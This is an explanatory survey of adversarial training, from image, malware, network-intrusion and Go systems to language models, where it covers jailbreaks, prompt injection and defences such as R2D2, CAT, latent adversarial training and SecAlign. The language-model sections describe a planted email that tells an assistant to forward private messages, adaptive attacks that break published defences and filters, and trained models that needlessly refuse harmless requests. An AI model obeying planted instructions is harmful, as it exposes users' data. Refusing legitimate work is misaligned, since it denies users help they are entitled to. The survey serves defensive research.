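In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained CIFAR-10 models against both L∞ and L1 changes. Their L∞ budget lets an attacker change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 4/255, or about 48 in total. Their L1 budget allows a total change of only 7.8, but that is enough to move seven values across their whole range from 0 to 1. They also trained a model on rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. In the last two columns of the table, the attacker can use whichever of the two kinds of change works on each image.

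| Changes used in training | L∞ attack | L∞ or L1 attack | L∞ attack or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| L1 | 53.4% | 53.1% | not tested |
| Rotations and shifts | 0.0% | not tested | 0.0% |

A developer can train against two kinds of change at once by running both attacks on each image and keeping the result with the higher loss. This raised accuracy to 61.1% against L∞ or L1 attacks and to 65.7% against L∞ attacks or rotations. Separate models trained against one attack each reached 71.0% for L∞ and 66.2% for L1, so a single model that matched them both could have scored 66.2% instead of 61.1%. Each extra kind of attack also adds to the training time. An attacker can still combine the two kinds of change, for example by adding a smaller L∞ change to a smaller rotation, which reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

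On MNIST's handwritten digits, training against several norms failed in a way that was harder to detect. Most pixels in these images are black, and the network learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. This stops an L∞ attacker, whose changes to black pixels are too small to reach the threshold. An L1 attacker can change a pixel enough to cross it, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so the gradient attacks used in training rarely found such changes. The model seemed robust to all the norms until Tramèr and Boneh tried attacks that need no gradients, which cut its accuracy to about 50%.

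*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a similar weakness in ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Their accuracy fell by 23.5 percentage points on average when the attacker could choose among several norms. The abstract instead describes this number as a gap between average and worst-case robustness, so the figure is only a rough guide.

### Fog, snow and other unforeseen attacks

A developer can't train against an attack nobody has thought of. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, imitated this by using six attacks only for testing. One uses the L1 norm. The others warp the image, alter its JPEG compression, or cover it with artificial fog, snow or a striped texture. The attacker picks the exact pattern of fog or snowflakes, which does much more damage than a random pattern.

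Each score compares the model's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy that adversarial training against that attack had achieved. A score of 100 means the model did as well as one trained against the attack. The results below are for 100 classes of ImageNet.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ attacks | Average score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
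| L∞, ε = 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, ε = 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, best setting | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Some L∞ training tripled the score against unforeseen attacks, but raising the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 lowered that score, even though the score against L∞ attacks kept rising. A developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would have picked a model that did worse against unforeseen attacks and on clean images.

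Training against L2 and L∞ attacks together took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the unforeseen score only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image distortions instead of attacks, takes little extra computation. It raised another network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing clean accuracy, though it gives much less protection than adversarial training.

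### Patches and physical objects

An attacker who sticks a patch on an object can change a few pixels by any amount but can't change the rest. For the linear classifier from the section on adversarial training, which has 3,072 input values and weights of size 0.01, a patch of 7 × 7 pixels covers 147 values, less than 5% of the image. If the image underneath is mid-grey, the patch can move each of these values by 0.5 and the score by about 0.74. That is about three-quarters of the 0.96 that comes from changing every value by 8/255, but the patch changes each value it covers by about 16 times the L∞ budget.

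A physical attack pattern has to keep working as the lighting and the camera's distance and angle change. Besides the road-sign stickers described earlier, researchers have fooled face-recognition systems with specially printed spectacle frames. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2020) found in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* that ordinary adversarial training and randomised smoothing gave little protection against such attacks. Training against rectangles placed at the most damaging spot in the image worked much better, even though no real sticker or pair of spectacles is an exact rectangle. The changes used in training therefore have to resemble the attack but don't have to match it exactly.

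### Inputs that must keep working

An attacker who modifies malware must keep it working, and no norm measures whether a change does that. Altering one byte can turn one instruction into another and make the program crash, so the attacker can't alter every byte slightly, as they would with pixels. But they can append a megabyte of unused data to the file without affecting how the program runs.

A developer can still use adversarial training by replacing the limit on pixel changes with a list of edits that keep a program working. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) describes training on versions of known attacks that need less computation. In the best case, this cut the success rate of the full attack from 90% to 5%.

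Network-intrusion detection has the same constraint, since altered traffic must still reach its target and do harm. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested eight attacks on 15 detectors that classify summaries of network connections. Alatawi crafted the attacks against one neural network, then tested whether they fooled the other detectors. Adversarial training reduced the attacks' average success rate from 0.56 to 0.25.

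Success rates varied widely around the average. After training, FGSM succeeded 3% of the time and PGD 5%, though both had been among the strongest attacks before. ZOO, which estimates gradients by querying a model, still succeeded 44% of the time, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, succeeded 39%. These two had been among the weaker attacks, so a defender relying on a ranking made before training would have focused on the wrong ones. Adding an ensemble of decision trees lowered the average to 0.03, but ZOO still succeeded 27% of the time.

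Real attackers would probably do better than these figures suggest. Alatawi trained and tested with the same eight attacks, all aimed at the same undefended network. The trained detectors also had an extra label for altered records, and a separate classifier identified which of the eight attacks had produced an altered record with 97% accuracy. The detectors may therefore have learned to spot traces of particular attack programs, which an attacker targeting the defended system needn't leave. However, the figures could also overstate what attackers can do, because the attacks changed the summaries directly, and some of the altered summaries may describe traffic that nobody could send.

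### Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go should be easier to defend than image classification, because an attacker can only make legal moves and the best programs play far better than any human. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) adds that Go involves no basic conflict between ordinary strength and robustness, since a perfect player would have both.

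*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The attacker loses to human amateurs. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the ring. Beginners can learn to defend against this "cyclic" attack.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions of this kind. KataGo became immune to the original attacker, but after further training against the new version, the attacker won 47% of 400 games. Tseng and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information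 from small areas of the board, with a vision transformer.

A visit is one step of the search a program carries out before it moves, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
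| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid it to recapture. The May 2024 version had trained on this attack and on the cyclic attack from December, but it lost to another variant of the cyclic attack that looks almost the same to a person.

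The defences did make attacks harder, and more search also helped. The December 2023 version lost 27% of games to the cyclic attacker at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train its opponent, and a human expert could copy several of the attacks by hand.

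The transformer result rules out the explanation that the weakness comes from convolutional networks processing the board piece by piece. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against copies of itself and so rarely encounters strategies it wouldn't use. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that the attacks on the transformer and on the nine-round defence both still rely on cyclic groups. This makes the result look worse for adversarial training, because the program still misjudged the pattern after training on many examples of it.

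The weakness seems to have lasted. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Go champion Ke Jie told livestream viewers in August 2026 that people could now beat the best programs by deliberately playing badly and chaotically, though he gave no win rates.

An experiment in quantum computing showed the same pattern. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on a decoder, a program that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. Adversarial training cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but also lowered the decoder's accuracy on clean inputs from about 96% to 94.5%. A new attacker trained against the improved decoder then found a different weakness.

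### The argument that robustness must cost accuracy

Nearly all the adversarially trained image classifiers described so far lost some accuracy on clean inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some kinds of data no training method could avoid this loss. They used an artificial task in which a classifier predicts a label y, either +1 or −1, from a list of numbers called features. The argument has three premises, given here with example values.

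1. One feature is reliable but imperfect. The feature x₀ equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise.

2. Many other features are almost useless alone but excellent together. There are d = 10,000 of them, each drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = 0.03. The sum of all 10,000 has the same sign as y about 99.9% of the time.

3. The attacker can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06. This moves the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so together they look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The change is much too small to flip x₀.

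A classifier that uses only x₀ is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To do better on clean inputs, a classifier must follow the weak features instead of x₀ in the 5% of cases where x₀ is wrong. But the attacker can take any input where x₀ is right and shift the weak features to make it indistinguishable from those cases. The classifier will then follow the weak features and be wrong.

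Inputs where x₀ is right are 19 times as common as those where it is wrong, so a classifier with a clean error rate of r can have a robust accuracy of at most 19r. At 99% clean accuracy, for example, robust accuracy can't exceed 19%. More training data wouldn't raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

Tramèr and Boneh used the same task to prove that robustness to one kind of attack can rule out robustness to another. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip x₀ but can barely change the weak features, since shifting all of them would take a budget of 600. A classifier therefore has to rely on the weak features to resist L1 attacks and on x₀ to resist L∞ attacks. No classifier can average better than 50% accuracy against the two attacks.

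### Two replies

The mathematics is sound, so the dispute is over whether photographs are like the artificial task. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L∞ distance between images of different classes in several standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair was 0.21 apart, almost seven times the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031. An attacker with that budget can't turn one class's images into another's, so the third premise fails. A classifier that gave every point the label of its nearest image would classify all these images correctly, and changing any of them by less than 0.105 wouldn't alter its answer.

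That classifier needs to know the labels of the test images in advance, so the reply shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not how to train one. Yang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on current training methods. The distances were measured only between images in the dataset, and a larger collection could contain closer pairs. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues described in the last section, people could no longer recognise the original object in hundreds of attacked images. Those images needn't resemble a real photograph of another class, but it isn't clear that the original label is still correct.

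Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, suggest why training might fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. They consider two classes shaped like round clouds of points in d dimensions. In some cases, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows roughly with √d. A classifier learned from few examples has a small error in each of its weights. These errors mostly cancel out on an ordinary input, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, √d is about 55, but real images are too unlike round clouds for this to predict how many examples they would need.

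Results since 2017 fit the replies better than they fit an unavoidable conflict between clean and robust accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 models have improved on both together, largely through extra training images. This doesn't refute Tsipras and colleagues, because both can improve until a model reaches a limit, and nobody knows where that limit lies for photographs.

### How much accuracy models lose now

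The fairest measurements of lost accuracy compare networks that differ only in training method. With adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 8/255, the network that Mądry and colleagues used lost 7.9 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the one that Kang and colleagues used lost 6.9 points on ImageNet classes.

For the newest adversarially trained models, there is only a rougher comparison with the best ordinary ones. The 2025 CIFAR-10 model from Wu and colleagues has 95.8% clean accuracy, while the best ordinarily trained models exceed 99%, so it makes at least four times as many mistakes on images that nobody has attacked. On ImageNet, the large AdvXL model has 83.9% clean accuracy, while ordinary models have passed 90%. The models in each pair also differ in size and training data, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap.

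### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues base their proposed geometric explanation, introduced in the last section, on what they call a perceptual manifold. A network's manifold for "cat" is the set of all images to which it assigns a "cat" probability of more than 90%. To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise, follow the gradient that raises the "cat" probability, and stop when that probability passes 90%.

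They then measure how widely many such samples spread. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along D independent directions, the participation ratio is:

d_PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

The ratio is k when variance is equal in k directions and zero in the others. The figure of about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is this ratio, and real photographs of one class score about 10. The gap is wider for larger images. An ordinary ImageNet network scored over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, against about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, scored over 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters.

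Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential misalignment. To illustrate why a set with more dimensions lies closer to other images, they use a random ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. With D = 3,072, this squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072. However, changing every value by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only 3, so the illustration does not explain why the set comes within an attacker's reach.

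The theory predicts that more robust networks have lower participation ratios and that random images lie further from those networks' manifolds. The first prediction held for the 18 CIFAR-10 networks in the last section, and the second also held. The most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250. For a few of their classes with the lowest ratios, the samples had begun to look like horses, dogs and deer, but nearly all the other samples looked like noise.

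Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become fully robust until their manifolds have as few dimensions as human concepts do. The experiments may not show this. People still see a cat in a photograph with faint noise added, so the set of images they accept as cats also extends in every direction, if only slightly. The figure of 10 dimensions describes existing photographs, which are a much smaller set.

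The two predictions also depend on how the samples are made. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops close to the random noise where it began, and random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A high participation ratio may therefore be partly a sign that the network is easy to fool, rather than the cause of it.

A highly robust network with a participation ratio in the thousands would count strongly against the theory. Salvatore and colleagues left out models that mask their gradients, because these are hard to sample, so their 18 networks may not have been varied enough to test this. None of the 18 was trained specifically to lower its participation ratio, so researchers could also train a network that way and see whether robust accuracy rises.

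## Adversarial training of language models

The two main forms of evasion against language models are jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user words a prompt to get around the model's refusals. In prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in an email, web page or document, and the model follows them when it reads that text for an honest user. The model's signature still verifies under both attacks, as it does under other evasion attacks.

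The two attacks call for different training. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's account of testing its own model, gives the example of a user who asks Gemini to summarise unread emails. One comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages. Forwarding an email is an ordinary task, so a model that refuses every harmful request might still do it. To resist the attack, the model has to tell the user's instructions apart from the data it reads, which current models do imperfectly.

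### Why the image recipe doesn't carry over

PGD needs inputs that it can change by small amounts. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no token lies halfway between two others, so an attacker has to search through combinations of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a string of 20 tokens has about 10^90 possible versions. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG, a widely used search method, needs about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with seven billion parameters. PGD needs only a few passes through a network.

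Text also has no obvious perturbation budget, as the reworded chatbot request showed, so Mazeika and colleagues let the attacker use any input. A language model has to learn never to give certain answers, whatever the input. This is a much broader requirement than the one for an image classifier trained against small changes, which learns to give the same answer everywhere near each image.

Deciding whether an attack has worked is also harder for a chatbot than for an image classifier. An image classifier is wrong when its label differs from the correct one, but a chatbot may refuse a request and then answer it anyway. Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether attacks had worked, and it agreed with people on 93% of replies, compared with 70% for an older method that looks for typical refusal phrases.

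Even a good judge can distort a low attack success rate. If 1% of attacks succeed and the judge wrongly counts 2% of the failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is about 3%. Prompt injections are often easier to score because a program can check whether the model called the tool the attacker wanted.

### Training on searched attack strings

HarmBench is a set of 510 harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences. Mazeika and colleagues used it to test 18 attack methods on 33 models. Each model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though none of the attacks worked on all 33 models. Among models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

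Earlier researchers had trained a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with poor results. Mazeika and colleagues instead kept updating the attacks during training, in a method called R2D2:

1. The program starts with a pool of 180 attack strings. Each is paired with the harmful answer it is meant to produce.

2. Before each weight update, the program picks eight strings and improves them with five steps of GCG against the current model. Reusing the strings in later updates saves most of the search time, much as "free" adversarial training reuses each batch of images.

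3. It computes a loss with three parts. One part falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely, and another as a fixed refusal becomes more likely. The last is the ordinary training loss on helpful conversations, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

4. It updates the weights, and after every 50 updates it replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

For an attack string x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, the loss is:

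−log(1 − p(h | x)) − log p(r | x) + ordinary training loss

Training took 500 updates, or 16 hours on eight graphics processors. GCG then succeeded against the model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The method protected less well against attacks unlike GCG, especially those written by another language model. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the trained model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a comparable model.

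The model became much less helpful than that small drop suggests. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, gave the R2D2 model 40 harmless requests, such as asking for a story, phrased as commands like the harmful requests in its training. It answered only 42.5% of them. The model had partly learned to refuse requests because of their phrasing, so it would refuse a harmless command but answer the same request phrased politely. It also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely.

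Standard knowledge tests had missed this because testers usually run them without the chat template. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions.

### Perturbing the input embeddings

Before a language model processes a token, it converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings are continuous, so PGD works on them. Xhonneux and colleagues used this to avoid the slow search for text:

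1. The program takes a harmful request and looks up its embeddings.

2. It adds a change δ to each embedding, within an L2 budget ε, and takes ten gradient steps that make a harmful answer more likely.

3. It trains the model to refuse despite the changes, and to make the harmful answer less likely.

4. In the version called CAT, it also trains on ordinary conversations. A second version, CAPO, does without them and instead penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

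*MixAT* (2025) points out that the altered embeddings generally match no real token. No user could therefore type these attacks, but the training still helped against attacks written in real text. The table gives results for 40 harmful requests. PAIR is an attack in which another language model writes the prompts.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|
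| Mistral 7B, original | 100% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 97.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 65.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 90.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 42.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% |

CAT gave good protection against GCG but little or none against PAIR on these two models. It also made Phi-3-Mini refuse about a third of the harmless requests. CAPO did better on both counts. (The paper's text gives PAIR's success against R2D2 as 40%, not the 60% in its table.)

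Xhonneux and colleagues describe the CAPO model as 100% robust, but another attack in the same paper succeeded against it 17.5% of the time. With only 40 requests, zero successful attacks is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

The protection came from the perturbations and not just from the extra training. When the researchers ran CAPO without the perturbations, GCG succeeded about as often as before. A single large gradient step worked roughly as well as ten, which resembles fast adversarial training for images, but they tested the single-step version only against GCG.

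By their count, R2D2 needed at least 299 times as many passes through the network as the new methods. This probably overstates the saving, because they assumed 2,000 updates with 32 attack strings each, based on R2D2's code, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with eight strings each. A graphics processor can also run many of GCG's passes at once.

It is still unclear why training on altered embeddings should protect a model against attacks made of real text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies this question mathematically in linear transformers trained on simple regression tasks. These models are far simpler than a chatbot. MixAT adds some real-text attacks to the training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT improved on CAT and CAPO with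 a similar running time.

### Perturbing internal activations

Ordinary safety training may suppress a harmful ability without removing it, so an unusual prompt can bring it back. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tried to reach such abilities by attacking the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

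1. The program runs a harmful request through the model and stops at four layers spread through the network.

2. At each of these layers, it uses PGD to find a change to the activations, within an L2 budget, that makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. It changes only the activations for the request, not those for the answer.

3. With these changes in place, it trains the weights to produce the refusal.

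4. It also trains on harmless conversations, or penalises changes in how the model responds to them.

The study combined this with embedding attacks and compared the result with ordinary refusal training. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B and the share of harmless requests the model answered.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and activation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
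| Strongest of six attacks on the original | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The training increased needless refusals very little, but the model's score on a general knowledge exam fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The true attack success rates may be even lower, because the automatic judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. But Sheshadri and colleagues found jailbreaks by hand that still worked on the trained model.

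In a separate comparison on Llama 2, the method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, which suggests that counting passes exaggerates the saving in compute.

### Preference training against injections

Training against prompt injection needs no list of harmful requests. The correct behaviour is always to do the user's task and ignore instructions in the data. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, used this to build training examples automatically:

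1. The program takes an ordinary task with some data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish.

2. It inserts the instruction from another, unrelated task into the data.

3. It records the answer to the user's task as the preferred response, and the answer to the inserted instruction as the rejected one.

4. It trains the model to favour the preferred response over the rejected one.

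An earlier defence, StruQ, trained only on the preferred response. For a classifier with ten labels, this would be enough, because making one label more likely makes the others less likely. A language model can produce so many different texts that raising the probability of one answer barely affects another. SecAlign therefore uses direct preference optimisation, a method for training a model on pairs of responses:

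loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x))])

Here x is the input with the planted instruction, a is the preferred response and b is the rejected one. The probability of a response is π under the model in training and π₀ under the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a hyperparameter. The loss is lower when the ratio of a's probability to b's is higher under the model in training than under the original.

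SecAlign prepares all its attacks in advance, whereas the min-max training used for images optimises them against the current weights. Even so, simple injections never succeeded against SecAlign in the tests, and the strongest optimised ones succeeded 1% of the time on Mistral 7B and 8% on Llama 3 8B. Those rates were 27% and 45% with StruQ, and 89% and 97% with no defence. Chen and colleagues concluded that SecAlign generalises well to unknown attacks.

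*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that applying SecAlign to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, made it much worse at AgentDojo, a test in which the model carries out tasks with software tools. The share of tasks it completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign had always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In AgentDojo this was often the user's own request, and the model returned nothing.

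Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning. It also uses the original model's responses as training answers, so training doesn't push the model towards another model's style. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo injections that succeeded | 14.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
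| Injections optimised with GCG that succeeded | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

The rise in completed tasks seems specific to this model, because three others completed slightly fewer tasks after the same training. The last row reports a test with a different set of tasks and an attacker who has the weights. Nearly half of the optimised injections still worked in that test, and the researchers say that prompt injection remains unsolved.

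### Reinforcement learning against automated attackers

Fixed training examples go out of date as the model improves. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), companies commonly run an automated attacker against a model, collect the injections that work and train the model on them. Shi and colleagues describe how Google similarly runs a set of adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini, and used the results in the adversarial fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5.

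The attacker can be a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. It writes an injection and earns a reward if the target carries out the task planted in it. The target can be trained the same way, earning a reward when it completes the user's task without carrying out the planted one. This training doesn't require a gradient through the text, so the attacks can be ordinary sentences, and the reward can depend on a long series of actions.

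The reward also has to discourage needless refusals. An assistant that never opened an email would block every injection sent by email, but would be useless. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) therefore counts a blocked attack as a success only if the model still finishes the user's task. The method first collects varied, successful attacks, then trains the defender on them. The researchers compared ways of generating these attacks by testing the trained defenders on attacks held out of training.

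In *CoER* (2026), the attacker and defender improve together. The attacker first learns from successful attacks written by two other language models, because otherwise it would rarely succeed at the start and so rarely earn a reward. The defender then trains against earlier attackers as well as the current one, which should keep it from forgetting how to resist old attacks.

KataGo was also trained in alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a new attacker could still often beat it. A language model faces a far larger range of possible attacks, so its success against the attackers used in training is only weak evidence that it will resist new ones.

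### Defences under adaptive attack

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences with attacks designed to defeat each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Three of the defences worked by training the model:

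| Defence | Aimed at | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% success on HarmBench |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% success on AgentDojo, up from 2% with fixed attacks |

More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. For images, by contrast, automated attacks have long worked better than human ones.

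Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so these results don't measure how much harder a defence makes an attack. A defence that forces an attacker to spend days on a search may still stop most opportunists.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on fixed attacks, and argue from experience with images that only attacks optimised during training give real robustness. R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training all use such attacks, but none was among the 12 defences tested, so the study can't show whether they would have done better. It does give some reason for caution, because its attack bypassed Data Sentinel, an injection detector trained with a min-max objective, in every case.

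Xhonneux and colleagues broke all the models they had trained with CAT and CAPO by changing the embeddings with no limit on the size of the change. A chatbot's ordinary users can't do this because they can send only text, but anyone who downloads the weights can.

Google reached a more favourable, though still modest, view of adversarial training. Shi and colleagues found that it can make a model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. They consider it necessary but not sufficient. They also found that models that are better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, because they also follow planted instructions better. Google therefore wants defences at every level, from the model to the hardware.

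### What filters add

A developer can put a filter before or after the model to block suspicious inputs or outputs. A customer may then not know whether the filter or the model's training stopped an attack, which makes the training hard to assess from outside. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by testing Gemini directly, without the extra safeguards in Google's products.

Anthropic's current models, Fable and Mythos, are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. If Fable blocks a biology question that Mythos answers, the safeguards around the model are therefore the cause, not a difference in its weights.

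These safeguards also block legitimate work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, says its classifiers would still block some harmless or borderline requests while the company improved the classifiers. They made fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch.

Anthropic also reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This finding covers the model and its safeguards together, and it isn't a success rate. How reassuring it is depends on how many people tried to find such a jailbreak, for how long and with what help. It does not rule out less severe jailbreaks.

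Against adaptive attacks, filters alone have done little better than adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters designed to detect prompt injections. Attacks got past three of them, including Google's Model Armor (tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro), more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. However, the attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which a company can keep secret. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence because they stop simple attacks using few resources.

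The Meta-SecAlign study also tested commercial models, including any filters their providers ran. Chen and colleagues fixed the attacks in advance and used a dummy tool to return text with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, injections succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, an instruction-following test on which they tried six attack techniques, the rates were 52.6% for GPT-5 and 74.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 4.0% for Meta-SecAlign.

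Newer models have since replaced both, but the gap between the tests matters for reading any provider's figures, because a model can be well protected in the kind of task its developer cares about most and poorly protected elsewhere. Low attack success rates against fixed attacks are also weak evidence of protection against adaptive ones. Meta-SecAlign's rate rose from 2% to 96% under adaptive attacks.

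### Repeated attempts

As with random guesses against an image classifier, a low success rate gives little protection from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

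| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | More than 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

To keep an attacker's chance below 1% over 100 attempts, a developer would need a rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger. It overstates the danger when an attacker repeats the same prompt to a model that always gives the same reply. Mazeika and colleagues tested models this way, with each model always picking the most likely next token, so sending a prompt a hundred times would give the same result as sending it once. Many chatbots add some randomness, so a repeated prompt may succeed after failing the first time.

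The formula also overstates the danger when some requests are much easier to unlock than others. Suppose a benchmark's 1% average comes from one request in a hundred that always gets through and 99 that never do. An attacker who wants an answer to one of those requests, chosen at random, has a 1% chance of getting it however many times they try. A tester can detect this variation by repeating the attack on each request and reporting the results separately.

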